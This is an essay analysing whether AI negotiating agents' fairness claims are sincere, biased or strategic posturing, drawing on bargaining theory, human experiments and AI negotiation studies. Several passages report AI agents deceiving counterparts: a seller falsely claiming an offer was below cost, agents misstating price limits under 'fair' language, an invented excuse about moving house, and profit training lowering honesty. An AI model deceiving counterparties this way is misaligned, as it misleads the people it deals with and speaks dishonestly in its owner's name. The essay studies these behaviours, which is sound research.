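# Sincere Conviction and Strategic Posturing in AI Agents' Fairness Claims

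## Fairness claims in bargaining and what may lie behind them

People who bargain over money often argue about fairness as well. A fairness claim is a statement in a negotiation that a division is fair or unfair, such as when a union calls a wage fair or a defendant calls a demand for damages unfair. Companies have begun to hand some of their bargaining to AI agents, programs that pursue a goal on someone's behalf without step-by-step supervision, and these agents make fairness claims too.

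Suppose that two firms have earned 100 from a joint sale and each sends an AI agent to agree on the split. One agent writes that 70 for its own side is only fair. The other agent reads the same words whatever the reason for them. The first agent may believe the claim. It may think a lower figure is fair but write 70 because the word "fair" might persuade the other agent. Or it may have no view on what is fair and write the sentence because negotiators often write sentences like it.

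Conviction means believing the fairness claim one makes, even if the belief is biased. Posturing means trying to get better terms by making a fairness claim one does not believe. Provisionally, a speaker is sincere when it says what it believes, even if the belief is badly wrong. For example, an agent that mistakenly believes 70 is fair, and says so, is sincere. An agent with no view on what is fair is not sincere by this definition, because it has no belief to report, but it is not concealing a lower figure either.

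### How a language model negotiates

The agents in the example are language models. Developers train these programs on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive, then train them further to follow instructions. Someone turns a model into a negotiator by writing a system prompt, which *Project Vend*, Anthropic's account of a model running an office shop, explains as the set of instructions given to the model. A negotiator's instructions name the side it represents, what that side wants and perhaps a style of bargaining. The model's context is everything it can see when it writes its next message: the instructions, the facts of the deal and the messages so far. Many models also write a reasoning trace, which is text that comes before the message and that the other negotiator normally does not see.

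*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which 253 people wrote instructions for AI negotiators. The organisers combined each set of instructions with standard facts about a sale, a lease or a job offer, and told every agent that it could walk away without a deal. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, so they differed only in their instructions. The winning agent reasoned at length before it replied. According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), its creator had instructed it to analyse its role, weigh each issue and set a walkaway threshold before every negotiation.

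In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, had AI agents trade real goods for 69 employees. Claude interviewed the employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and their answers became system prompts for their agents. The agents haggled in ordinary language, without a fixed protocol or human approval, and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

One of those deals contains a fairness claim. A seller's agent offered a ten-year-old folding bike for about $75. The buyer's agent, whose owner had asked it to talk like an exasperated cowboy, replied that $75 was fair for a bike in good shape, mentioned the tyres and the latch, and proposed to "meet in the middle" at $55. They settled on $65. $55 is the middle only if the buyer had started at $35, and the buyer's agent made no such bid in the exchange that Anthropic published. The model may have judged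 $55 fair for a worn bike, or it may have wanted a low number to sound like a compromise. The messages fit either reading. In another run, the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 acted for the same seller and sold the bike to the same buyer for $38. The owners' ratings don't settle what was fair either. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both parties, they rated the stronger model's deals at 4.05 and the weaker model's at 4.06, although the stronger model got better prices.

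In the same market, one agent excused a slow reply by writing that it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that the model was playing the part of a human interacting online. The excuse was false and brought no obvious advantage. An agent could make a claim about fairness for the same reason, without holding any view about what is fair.

These agents are already in commercial use. In 2022, Walmart adopted an autonomous platform for renegotiating supplier contracts, as Vaccaro and colleagues note, and MIT Sloan reports that Maersk and Vodafone also use AI agents for supplier deals. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) describes companies still working out how much authority to give the software.

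### What people call fair when they have a side

People's views of fairness shift with their interests even when they have nobody to persuade. A self-serving bias is a shift in what someone believes to be fair toward what benefits their own side. David Messick and Keith Sentis demonstrated one in 1979, and *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports their figures. They asked people how much someone should get for working 10 hours at a task if another person had received $25 for working 7 hours. People who had worked the 10 hours in the scenario said $35.24 on average, while those who had worked the 7 hours said $30.29. The hours and the $25 were the same in both cases, so the $4.95 difference came from whose pay it was.

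The extra pay people assigned themselves may reflect their choice of fairness rule. Equal pay per hour would give the 10-hour worker $35.71, and equal pay per person would give $25. People's average answer for themselves is close to equal hourly pay, while their average answer for somebody else is about halfway between the two rules. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, repeat a suggestion that people who have put in less work tend to favour equality and people who have put in more tend to favour proportion. If so, someone can reach a convenient figure without making anything up, by relying on whichever defensible rule pays more. The agent that wants 70 from the joint sale has the same choice between an even split and a split by contribution.

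Thompson and Loewenstein point out that Messick and Sentis used a questionnaire about hypothetical situations. This makes the study weaker evidence about how people divide real pay. It also makes posturing an unlikely explanation for the results, because the respondents had no opponent to impress and nothing to gain from their answers.

The ambiguity returns when real money is involved. In a 1974 study by Van Avermaet, which Thompson and Loewenstein also recount, people who had filled in a questionnaire received $7.00, took what they thought was their share and posted the rest to another participant. Those who had worked longer and completed more kept $4.68. Those who had done less on both counts still kept $3.33, only 17 cents under half. But Van Avermaet had not told them to take a *fair* share, so some may have known that they were taking too much. Asking people about their motives would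 not fully resolve this, since they may not notice the influence of their own interests. In-Mind's *Fairness Judgments* cites preliminary evidence of this. Someone who is unaware of that influence is biased but still sincere under the provisional definition.

### Three shares and two differences

Three numbers distinguish self-serving bias from posturing. The claimed share, *c*, is what a negotiator publicly calls fair for its own side. The believed share, *f*, is what it privately considers fair while in its role. The neutral share, *n*, is what the same negotiator would consider fair with no stake in the outcome. Posturing appears as overstatement, *c* − *f*, and self-serving bias as *f* − *n*.

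Suppose the agent in the joint sale claims 70, privately believes 62 is fair, and would have said 50 if it were judging a dispute between strangers. Its overstatement is 70 − 62 = 8 and its bias is 62 − 50 = 12, which together account for the gap of 20 between its public claim and the neutral judgment. Someone who knows only the public claim and the neutral judgment can't tell how much of that gap is overstatement and how much is bias.

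| Case | *c* | *f* | *n* | Overstatement | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The running example | 70 | 62 | 50 | 8 | 12 |
| Conviction alone | 70 | 70 | 50 | 0 | 20 |
| Posturing alone | 70 | 50 | 50 | 20 | 0 |
| Claiming less than one believes fair | 55 | 62 | 50 | −7 | 12 |
| No view while in the role | 70 | none | 50 | undefined | undefined |

The neutral share is a baseline for one particular judge and need not be the morally correct answer. An experimenter cannot obtain it just by asking a negotiator to be impartial. Thompson and Loewenstein asked students who were about to bargain over wages what a neutral third party would consider fair, and the union side still named a higher figure than the management side, so those answers are believed shares. The Messick and Sentis gap of $4.95 is likewise the difference between the positions of two people who each had a stake, and it does not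 measure how far either position was from a neutral judgment.

Overstatement can be negative, meaning that an agent asks for less than it thinks fair. It may do this because it wants the deal to go through, or because its owner wants to be liked. One participant in Anthropic's market told Claude that he should come across as nice and "not a haggler". *When Agents Meet* (Venkit, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports related behaviour in tests at the software company Salesforce. Seller agents negotiating over a car gave away preferred models, colours and interiors while the final price moved by less than $1,000, and they did worse when they knew the buyer's priorities. But the tests measured concessions, and an agent can concede a great deal without holding any opinion about what it was owed. Showing that these agents' overstatement was negative would require knowing what shares they believed were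 fair.

This subtraction assumes that the bargainer has a believed share, *f*. That is a safe assumption for the students, but there is serious doubt about whether a language model has one. If it does not, the 20 points between the claim and the neutral judgment cannot be divided into bias and posturing.

### Why the difference matters

Negotiations sometimes end without agreement even though both sides could have gained from one. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) review their own experiments in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* and identify self-serving views of fairness as an important cause of these impasses. If each agent in the joint sale believes that 62 is fair for its own side, the two shares add up to 124, but there is only 100 to divide.

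That alone would not stop a deal if the agents cared only about money, since any positive amount beats nothing. Thompson and Loewenstein argue that people also compare their result with the other party's, and may block a settlement that would serve them best if they think it is unfair. Loewenstein makes the same point in Scientific American's *A Fun DIY Science Goodie*, writing that people will often accept a loss rather than a payoff they consider unfair.

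Suppose a negotiator believes its fair share is *f* and receives a final offer *x* below that, and each unit of shortfall reduces its satisfaction by an extra *k*. Accepting is then worth *x* − *k*(*f* − *x*) and refusing is worth 0, so the negotiator accepts only if *x* is at least *kf*/(1 + *k*). The share it claims does not affect this threshold. For illustration, take *k* = 2 and two agents that both claim 70. One that believes 62 is fair refuses anything under about 41, while one that believes 50 is fair accepts anything down to about 33. An offer of 40 therefore produces an impasse with the first agent and a deal with the second.

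Thompson and Loewenstein found the corresponding pattern among 21 pairs of business students who played a union and a steel company. The students privately wrote down a fair wage, knowing that it would not affect their grade, and then bargained only by exchanging written offers. Union players named $10.61 on average and management players $10.46. Each additional ten cents between a pair's two figures was associated with about 1.4 more days on strike. Under the exercise's payoff rules, a strike of average length (7.4 days) cost the union about $644,000 and the company about $1.56 million, while the fifteen-cent difference between the average fair wages was worth $600,000 to the union and $750,000 to the company. Since the students could not speak, no fairness claim can have caused the delay. The result is a correlation, and the gap accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in strike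 length. But the students judged fairness before they bargained, so a bitter strike is unlikely to have produced the disagreement.

A posturer, by contrast, should give way once holding out is likely to lose more than it gains, though some have reason to persist. Babcock and colleagues mention defendants who go to court repeatedly and may fight a losing case for the sake of precedent, and an AI agent that bargains with hundreds of suppliers is in a similar position. Its instructions may also set a walkaway threshold unrelated to fairness. In the negotiation tournament, agents routinely walked away from a competitor whose author had told it to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. This shows that AI agents do reach impasse, but walking away is poor evidence that an agent thought the terms unfair.

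The agent on the other side of the joint sale has to decide how to respond to the demand for 70. If the demand is posturing, the agent can hold firm and wait, because a fairness claim of this kind is what economists call cheap talk, a message that takes no sacrifice to send, binds nobody and cannot be checked. If the conviction is sincere, holding firm risks losing the deal. Reasons have a better chance then, especially those the believer works out for itself. In mock lawsuits that Babcock and colleagues ran, 35% of pairs failed to settle, against 4% when both sides had first listed the weaknesses of their own case. 凤凰网科技's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026) relays an October 2026 Financial Times report that Anthropic was weighing how wary its agents should be of AI counterparts, and was asking law firms how lawyers serve a client while still considering whether the outcome is fair.

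A biased agent can turn down deals that would profit its owner while sincerely reporting that the other side was unreasonable. A posturing agent may get its owner better terms, but it does so by saying things in the owner's name that it does not believe, and some owners will not want that.

An evaluator who tests the model before or after its release has to decide what to repair. Overstatement is a failure of honesty, but bias is a failure of judgment, so training a model to report its beliefs faithfully would not correct it. The evaluator also has to find out whether the fault lies in the model or in its instructions. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a follow-up in which agents traded books, found that the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did, whereas the tournament found large differences between agents that shared a model but had different instructions.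 Neither measured fairness beliefs, so an evaluator would have to vary both the model and the instructions. Reading the agents' messages will not be enough. When Venkit and colleagues simulated networks of agents trying to persuade one another, the agents admitted a change of mind in fewer than 0.2% of messages, although internal probes showed that their underlying choices had moved.

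## Posturing: fairness claims used as leverage

Posturing works only if the other side responds to the agent's words, and it is not obvious why the other side should. The claim to 70 in the joint sale is cheap talk, since an agent that thought 50 was fair could have written the same sentence. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s, and their answer depends on how far the speaker and the listener want the same outcome.

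### When the listener learns nothing

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, use the example of a job candidate called Sally to explain the problem. A firm wants to give her a demanding job if her ability is high and an undemanding one if it is low, but only Sally knows which it is. If she would be happier in the job that suits her ability, the firm can believe what she tells it, because lying would put her in the wrong job. But suppose the demanding job pays better and Sally wants it whatever her ability. She will then say that her ability is high even if it is low, so the firm learns nothing from the claim.

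A claim to deserve 70 looks like the second case. Suppose that by some rule both agents accept, a deserving negotiator has earned 70 and an undeserving one has earned 50. The listener cannot see which it faces, thinks the two equally likely and would like to pay each its due. If it paid 70 to anyone who wrote "I deserve 70", both types would write it, since the extra money is worth as much to one as to the other. The probability that a speaker who makes the claim is deserving is then

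(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5,

which is what the listener believed before it read the message. It should ignore the claim and offer 60, the average of the two. The deserving negotiator loses 10 because it has no way to set itself apart.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses cases where the speaker wants to exaggerate, but only up to a point. It shows that in equilibrium, when neither side can do better by changing its own strategy, the speaker reveals only the range in which the truth lies. Suppose a negotiator's deserved share could be anything from 40 to 80, each value equally likely, and that it would like 5 more than it deserves. Exact claims can't remain credible, because if the listener believed them, every speaker would add 5, the listener would learn to subtract 5, and speakers would add more.

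Vague claims can still be informative when speakers want more than they deserve. Suppose speakers who deserve less than 50 call their contribution "modest" and the rest call theirs "large", and the listener gives 45 to the first group and 65 to the second. A negotiator that deserves 48 but wants 53 will truthfully say "modest", because 45 is only 8 below what it wants, while 65 is 12 above. If speakers want *b* more than they deserve, the dividing line between the two claims falls at 60 − 2*b*. At *b* = 10 the line reaches 40, the bottom of the range, and no informative claim is left.

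An agent instructed to get as much as it can will aim for far more than 10 extra. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, in the extreme case where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, talk helps neither side more than meaningless noise would.

### Why the claim can still move the listener

Two agents splitting 100 have exactly opposed interests over how to divide it, but both get nothing if either walks away, so they share an interest in reaching some agreement. This limited common interest can be enough for talk to carry information. Farrell and Rabin credit *Cheap talk can matter in bargaining* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) with showing that this can happen in negotiations.

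In an example unrelated to fairness, Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019) examined millions of online bargaining exchanges in *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*. They found that items listed at multiples of $100 drew offers 8% to 12% lower but were 15% to 25% more likely to sell. They argue that some sellers use a round number to show that they will cut the price for a quick sale. Any seller can list a round number, but one who is in no hurry has little reason to, because buyers respond with lower offers.

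A fairness claim could separate speakers in the same way if it brought both better terms and a greater risk of impasse. In the earlier example, one agent believes 62 is fair, the other believes 50 is fair, and each loses an extra 2 in satisfaction for every unit it gets below the amount it believes is fair. Suppose an agent that claims 70 gets 60 in seven negotiations out of ten and no deal in the other three, while an agent that makes no claim always gets 50.

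- For the agent that believes 62 is fair, a sure 50 is worth 50 − 2 × 12 = 26. Claiming is worth 0.7 × (60 − 2 × 2), or about 39.
- For the agent that believes 50 is fair, a sure 50 is worth 50. Claiming is worth 0.7 × 60 = 42.

Only the agent with the higher believed share makes the claim. If claims succeeded more than 83% of the time, the other agent would make them too, and the listener would again learn nothing from them. These success rates are invented, and a real listener might respond differently. But the example shows that a listener can learn from a claim how hard the speaker will hold out without learning whether the speaker is right about what is fair.

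Posturers can also exploit a listener that wants to give speakers what they deserve. Suppose that, in the case of the deserving and undeserving negotiators, 40% of the undeserving ones refuse to lie. A speaker that claims 70 is then deserving with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.625. The listener should offer that speaker 62.5, and should offer 50 to a speaker that makes no claim. A posturer therefore gains 12.5 because others are honest. People may behave in roughly this way. Farrell and Rabin remark that people seem to lie less, and to question each other less, than game theory suggests they should. They point to an experiment by Valley and colleagues in which bargainers who could talk captured more of the available gains than theory allows for purely self-interested bargainers with private information.

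Fairness claims also tend to come with reasons, which a listener can sometimes check. If an agent writes "we supplied 70% of the parts, so 70 is fair", the other side can count the parts, but counting won't settle whether the split should be based on parts supplied. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats claims that nobody can verify and claims that nobody can fake as two ends of a continuum. Many arguments about fairness fall between them, and a premise that can be checked can make a conclusion that can't be checked more believable.

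A fairness claim may help secure a deal even if no one believes it. Almost any division of the 100 beats no deal, so each agent's best demand depends on what it expects the other to accept. A proposal based on a principle, such as an even split or a split by contribution, stands out from the other possible divisions, so both sides can settle on it. Farrell and Rabin cite experiments in which talk helped people coordinate when they wanted to reach agreement but preferred different agreements. Such a claim gives little evidence of conviction, because it would work just as well for a speaker with no view about what is fair.

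### What an appeal to principle commits the speaker to

In *Strategic Uses of Argument* (1995), the political theorist Jon Elster argues that negotiators who present self-interest as principle limit what they can ask for. If they appeal to a principle and then drop it as soon as it becomes inconvenient, they look like hypocrites. A principle that fits their interests too neatly also invites suspicion, so a careful negotiator may choose one that requires a small concession.

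In the joint sale, the agent that wins 70 by arguing for a split by contribution has to accept 30 next time if the other firm supplies 70% of the value. Even splits would have given it 50 each time, so it earns 100 over the two sales either way. Arguing for a split by contribution therefore earns it more only if it expects to be the larger contributor more often or can drop the rule when it contributes less. To the extent that it can't drop the rule, its claim of principle binds it.

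AI agents may avoid being held to their earlier fairness claims more easily than people do. An agent that starts each negotiation in a fresh context has no record of the principle it relied on last time, so a firm's agent could argue for a split based on contribution in one sale and an equal split in the next without intending to deceive. The other side would have to keep a record of these claims and hold the firm to them.

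Parties to international climate negotiations can also choose among fairness principles. In *On the Self-Interested Use of Equity in International Climate Negotiations*, Lange, Löschel and colleagues (2010) surveyed people around the world who were involved in climate policy. They asked how strongly different countries and regions supported equity rules such as equal emissions per person or making polluters pay, then compared the answers with what each rule would cost that country or region. The ranking of the rules by cost helped to explain the support respondents perceived, which was higher for cheaper rules.

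This is evidence that interests shape which fairness arguments negotiators make, but it does not establish posturing. The respondents reported how they saw whole countries' positions, and a delegation may sincerely believe in the rule that costs it least. To distinguish posturing from sincere belief, Lange and colleagues would have needed to know what shares the delegates believed were fair, as well as what they argued in public.

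### Does fairness language sway an AI listener?

AI negotiators make both factual claims and fairness claims, but an experimenter can check only the factual ones. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) includes a negotiation with both. A seller run by Claude Sonnet 5 had a cost of 22.4 but falsely told the buyer that an offer of 25 was below cost. The seller then offered 34 as a "final reasonable middle ground". That is close to the midpoint between the buyer's 25 and the seller's opening price of 45, but well above the 26.6 that the item was worth to the buyer. No fact about the costs makes "reasonable" true or false. The bluff also failed, because the seller went on to reject an offer of 26 and both sides lost a profitable deal.

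Binkyte (2025), in *Interactional Fairness in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, tested whether the way an agent argues for an unequal split affects how another agent responds. One agent proposed a division of ten tokens, and a second agent accepted or rejected it. Both ran on GPT-4, which is now several generations old. Binkyte told the proposer which split to ask for, whether to be respectful or dismissive, and whether to give clear or vague reasons. The task was either collaborative or competitive. Each of the 24 combinations ran five times, and the table shows how many of the five offers the second agent accepted.

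| Tone and reasons | 5:5, collaborative | 5:5, competitive | 6:4, collaborative | 6:4, competitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respectful, clear | 5 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Respectful, vague | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Dismissive, clear | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Dismissive, vague | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The listener rejected all 40 offers of 7:3. It accepted 6:4 only when a respectful proposer gave clear reasons in a collaborative task, and then only three times out of five. A good argument therefore gained the proposer one extra token, and only in that setting. Rudeness could lead the listener to reject an equal split.

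The accepted 6:4 messages used the language of fairness. One proposer wrote that the split would "fairly represent the tasks and responsibilities" of each side, and the listener replied that the proposal was fair given the work the proposer would be doing. But the proposer already had instructions to ask for six tokens when it wrote about workload. Whatever the model did or didn't believe, it was justifying a number that Binkyte had chosen, as a posturer would.

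Binkyte varied tone and reasons but did not vary fairness claims separately. Calling an offer fair did not guarantee acceptance. One dismissive proposer called an equal split "a fair division," and the listener rejected it because of the tone. The instructions asked the listener to assess tone and justification, which makes its sensitivity to them less surprising. The experiment weakly supports the idea that a fair-sounding case can win acceptance for a slightly unequal offer, but does not support it for a very unequal one.

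### How often agents appeal to fairness

Binkyte's agents argued as instructed, but Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, let agents choose their own arguments. Two agents drew on a shared pool of resources for private projects. Each sent up to five messages, and then both bought what they wanted. If together they tried to buy more than the pool held, both scored nothing. The main experiment used Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash in 720 four-round games.

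Talking helped these agents, as the theory predicts for partners whose interests partly overlap. Where their goals conflicted most, pairs that could talk earned 63.2% of the best possible joint reward, against 18.0% for pairs that could not. The agents appealed to fairness in 502 of the 2,880 rounds (17.4%) and used threatening language in 2.4%. Another language model identified the appeals and threats, and on a sample of 40 rounds its labels for fairness appeals agreed reasonably well with a human's (0.66, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

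These appeals were labeled as fairness claims whether or not the speaker meant them. Appeals were about twice as common in rounds that fell short of the best joint result without overdrawing the pool (23.6%) as in rounds that reached it (11.9%). This doesn't show that the appeals did harm, since a hard conflict over a scarce resource could produce both an appeal and a poor result.

Yao and colleagues also looked for fairness that agents adopted as a shortcut. In 12.5% of rounds, both agents asked for identical amounts of a shared resource. Nearly half of those rounds, 6.1% of the total, had suboptimal outcomes, and the researchers call these cases perfunctory fairness. In one case, an agent explained that six units of stone would let it run a valuable project twice. Its partner suggested five each as "a middle ground", and the two agreed to that without working through the alternatives.

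The 6.1% figure counts purchases, not how often agents appealed to fairness without checking the allocation. Agents can split a resource equally without using the word "fair", or call a split fair after careful calculation. When Yao and colleagues showed one pairing, Qwen 3.5 Flash with GPT-5 mini, the details of each other's projects, perfunctory fairness fell from 5.0% to 1.7%. Because the agents largely stopped dividing equally once they could see what they would lose, the equal splits look more like a convenient way of reaching agreement than posturing, although an individual agent may still have gained from some of them.

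### When the listener can check

Visible payoffs also let an agent challenge a fairness claim. Erdogan and colleagues had two copies of GPT-5.1 trade two kinds of goods, each knowing exactly what every unit was worth to the other. One agent made a counteroffer that raised its own share of the gains from 26.7% to 93.3% and called it "more balanced". Its counterpart objected, and they then reached a more even agreement.

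This exchange does concern a fairness claim, and the speaker could have known that the claim was doubtful. Its instructions were to maximise its own gain and, when it knew the other side's values, to calculate what each serious offer would be worth to that side. Posturing is a natural reading, but the model may instead have written "balanced" as a customary way to introduce a counteroffer, or to describe the number of units changing hands rather than their value. Erdogan and colleagues present the conversation as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often agents make such claims or how often their counterparts object.

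It does show why private information matters to a posturer. Because the listener could see both sets of values, it could test the claim "more balanced" with arithmetic. If it had known only its own values, it could have seen that its gain was shrinking, but not that the speaker would end up with nearly everything.

### Training for a better price

Developers may train a model to negotiate better by rewarding it for the money it makes. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) examines how this affects honesty. Buyer and seller agents haggled over cheap goods such as rice and soap. Each had a limit price, the most the buyer would pay or the least the seller would take, and in some conditions only one side knew both limits. GPT-5.2 rated the honesty of what the better-informed agent said about its limit, on a scale where 0 was an outright lie, 1 was misleading but technically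 true, and 4 was fully helpful.

Five untrained models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, averaged between 1.01 and 1.26 when they had the information advantage. Theory predicts that the informed side will take most of the available gain, but sellers that knew both limits took only 28% to 42% of it, even while making misleading claims. Without a comparison group of honest sellers, it is impossible to say whether those claims helped a little, hurt or made no difference.

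Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards behaviour that scores well. The agent scored its share of the available gain, or zero if there was no deal, with no reward for deception. Training the buyer cut prices by about 45% of the available gain and lowered its honesty rating by about 0.35. Training the seller raised prices by 35% or 47%, depending on the training method, and lowered its honesty rating by 0.44 or 0.72. With the method that produced the larger drop in honesty, the average price was above the buyer's limit, so buyers lost money by agreeing.

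The honesty ratings cover factual claims about price limits, not fairness claims. The judge also saw the offers alongside the messages, so part of the drop may reflect harsher demands rather than falser statements. Still, fairness language appears throughout the published conversations. A bread seller run by Claude Opus 4.7 said it could not go below $2.30, which it called "a fair bakery premium". Its actual limit was $1.32. The judge could mark the stated limit as a lie but had no way to mark the fairness claim as one, even though a price of $2.30 gave the seller about three-quarters of the gain.

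In two negotiations over a bag of salt, the seller could accept no less than $4.52 and the buyer could pay no more than $6.17. Before training, the Qwen seller said it was happy to offer a fair price and asked for $5.50, which would have given it 59% of the gain from the trade. A version trained by bargaining against itself used almost the same fairness language, saying it was looking for a fair price that would benefit both parties, but asked for $7.00, which was 83 cents more than the salt was worth to the buyer.

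One example can't establish a pattern, and this one doesn't show whether the model's believed share changed. If the trained model would still privately name a price near the middle as fair, training increased its overstatement. If it would now name $7.00, training changed its judgment of what is fair, and the claim is biased rather than insincere. Or it may have learned to ask for more while attaching the same stock phrase to any price. Rewarding profit doesn't favor any of these outcomes over the others, as long as the buyer pays.

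### What posturing predicts

A posturer makes a fairness claim for its effect on someone, so the claim should change when the possible effect changes. The agent in the joint sale might claim 70 to a counterpart with room to concede, claim 60 to one that is likely to walk out, and make no claim to one whose offer follows a fixed formula that ignores messages. If the agent is posturing, its private answer about what is fair should stay the same in all three cases. If that answer is a share of 50, the agent would be overstating by 20 in the first case and 10 in the second. A larger prize should also raise the claim without changing the private answer, provided that the size of the prize doesn't affect who deserves what.

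An agent with pure conviction would call a share of 70 fair both in private and to any audience. It might still accept less to save the deal, so an experimenter has to compare the shares the agent calls fair across these settings rather than its offers.

A steady public claim is weaker evidence of conviction than it appears because, by Elster's argument, a posturer has good reason to repeat the same principle to everyone, especially if its counterparts share what it told them. A changing claim is ambiguous too, since an agent with no view of its own may give different figures just because the prompt is worded differently. The private answer may also change, because a negotiator may come to believe an argument it first made for advantage. Testing the prediction therefore requires measuring the public and private figures together, with the facts of the deal held constant and no reason for the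 agent to distort its private answer.

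## Conviction: believing one's own favourable view of fairness

The agent that claims 70 from the joint sale may really believe that 70 is fair, even if it would have called 50 fair for two strangers. People can hold beliefs like this, and *Fair Shares* (Konow, 2000) suggests how they form. Someone dividing money wants more of it but feels uncomfortable taking more than they think is fair. They can ease the discomfort by taking less, or by coming to think that a larger share is fair.

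### Konow's model

Suppose one person decides alone how to split a sum. Konow's model has that person settle on two quantities: *y*, the amount they take, and *f*, the amount they believe it is fair to take. They do so in the way that maximises

*v*(*y*) − φ(*y* − *f*) − ψ(*f* − η).

- *v*(*y*) is the satisfaction the money brings. It rises with *y*, but each extra dollar adds less than the one before.
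- φ(*y* − *f*) is the discomfort of taking an amount that differs from what one believes is fair. It is zero when the two are equal and grows faster and faster as they move apart. Psychologists call this kind of tension cognitive dissonance.
- η is the person's detached view, the share they would call fair if they had no stake, which is the neutral share *n*. ψ(*f* − η) is the cost of believing something else. Konow has in mind the work of finding arguments for a convenient belief and the unpleasantness of rationalising.

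Without the last term, anyone could take everything with a clear conscience by believing they deserved it all. The formula describes the beliefs people end up with, whether or not they adjust them deliberately.

Suppose the sum is 100, the detached view is 50, and every unit of money is worth 1, which simplifies Konow's assumption about *v*. Let the cost of discomfort be (*y* − *f*)²/16 and the cost of self-deception be (*f* − η)²/24. The person stretches the belief to 62, where any further stretching would add more to the cost of self-deception than the extra money is worth. They then take 8 more than they believe is fair, because beyond that point the extra discomfort outweighs the extra money. This gives them 70, less 4 for discomfort and 6 for self-deception, which leaves 60, compared with 50 from an honest even split.

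Konow gets four types of people by letting either cost become so high that the person will not pay it at all.

| Type | What the person will not do | Believes fair | Takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | Either | 50 | 50 |
| Selfish | Change the belief | 50 | 58 |
| Self-deceptive | Take more than they believe is fair | 62 | 62 |
| Selfish and self-deceptive | Neither is ruled out | 62 | 70 |

The selfish person knows that 58 is too much, while the self-deceptive person takes more and sees nothing wrong with it. *Double Standards* (Croson and Konow, 2007) distinguishes a self-centred bias, in which people behave unfairly and admit it, from a self-serving bias, which changes their belief about what is fair.

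The model also implies that people who are more troubled by unfairness take less but deceive themselves more about what is fair. Because they have taken less, they would get more satisfaction from another dollar, so they gain more from a justification for taking it.

### Dividing money for oneself and then for strangers

Konow tested the model on 360 students at Loyola Marymount University. Most of them folded letters and put them in envelopes for what looked like a university fundraising appeal. In the key sessions, everyone had time to finish ten letters, but Konow credited one member of each pair with 55 to 75 cents a letter and the other with 45 to 25 cents. Each pair had $10 to share. The instructions said the difference in credit was completely arbitrary and did not reflect the quantity or quality of anyone's work.

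Konow expected people without a stake to ignore the difference. Under his accountability principle, people deserve more for things they can influence, such as how many letters they finish, and neither more nor less for things they can't. Two people who each finished ten letters should therefore get $5 each.

Economists call someone who divides money without needing anyone's consent a dictator. In one group, 24 dictators received a fixed fee and divided the earnings of two other people. In another, 36 dictators each divided money between themselves and an anonymous counterpart with a lower credit. After these 36 had explained their choice on a questionnaire, Konow gave them a task he had not mentioned before. They received another $3, whatever they decided, to divide the earnings of two strangers, one with the same high credit as the dictator and the other with the same low credit as the counterpart.

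This last decision is meant to expose the dictator's belief. The dictator can no longer gain anything, so *v*(*y*) drops out of the formula. If the dictator still holds the belief formed during the first decision, only the discomfort of departing from it is left to minimise, and they do that by giving the stranger in the matching position exactly the share they believe is fair. A dictator who knowingly took too much should go back to an even split, having no reason to be unfair on a stranger's behalf, while one who has come to believe that people with a higher credit deserve more money should favour the stranger as well.

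The three kinds of decision therefore supply the three quantities in the model, and an experimenter can give a language model the same decisions. A design like Croson and Konow's, which compares only people who have a stake with people who don't, can measure only the combined effect of the two biases.

### How much of the unfairness people believed in

Dictators with no stake largely agreed about what was fair. They gave the person with the higher credit 0.508 of the total on average, and seven out of eight behaved exactly as the accountability principle predicts. In other sessions, where everyone had the same credit but some people finished more letters, dictators with no stake divided the money roughly in proportion to the work.

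The 36 dictators with a stake took an average of 0.592 of the money for themselves and then gave 0.558 to the stranger in their position. The difference is too small to be statistically reliable, because many of them split the money evenly both times. The unfair dictators, those who took more than half, took 0.732 for themselves and gave the stranger 0.591. Both figures are clearly above one half and clearly different from each other. On average, these dictators took more than they believed was fair, and they also believed that more than half was fair.

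The decisions of 31 dictators fitted the model. Going by Konow's percentages, 14 were fair, 9 self-deceptive, 5 selfish, and 3 both selfish and self-deceptive. Their written comments tended to match these classifications. A selfish dictator wrote, "I took advantage of the position I was put in." A self-deceptive dictator wrote, "For some reason I believed that I was getting more money for a reason."

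To measure how much of the unfairness came from self-deception, Konow took each unfair dictator in this group and divided the stranger's excess over half by the dictator's own excess. The average was 57%. Dividing the group averages instead gives about 39%, because the stranger received 9.1 points more than half and the dictators had taken 23.2 points more than half. The results differ because Konow's average counts every dictator equally, so one who took 55% and gave the stranger the same counts as much as one who took everything and then split the strangers' money evenly. The gap suggests that the people who took the most were more often the ones who knew it was unfair.

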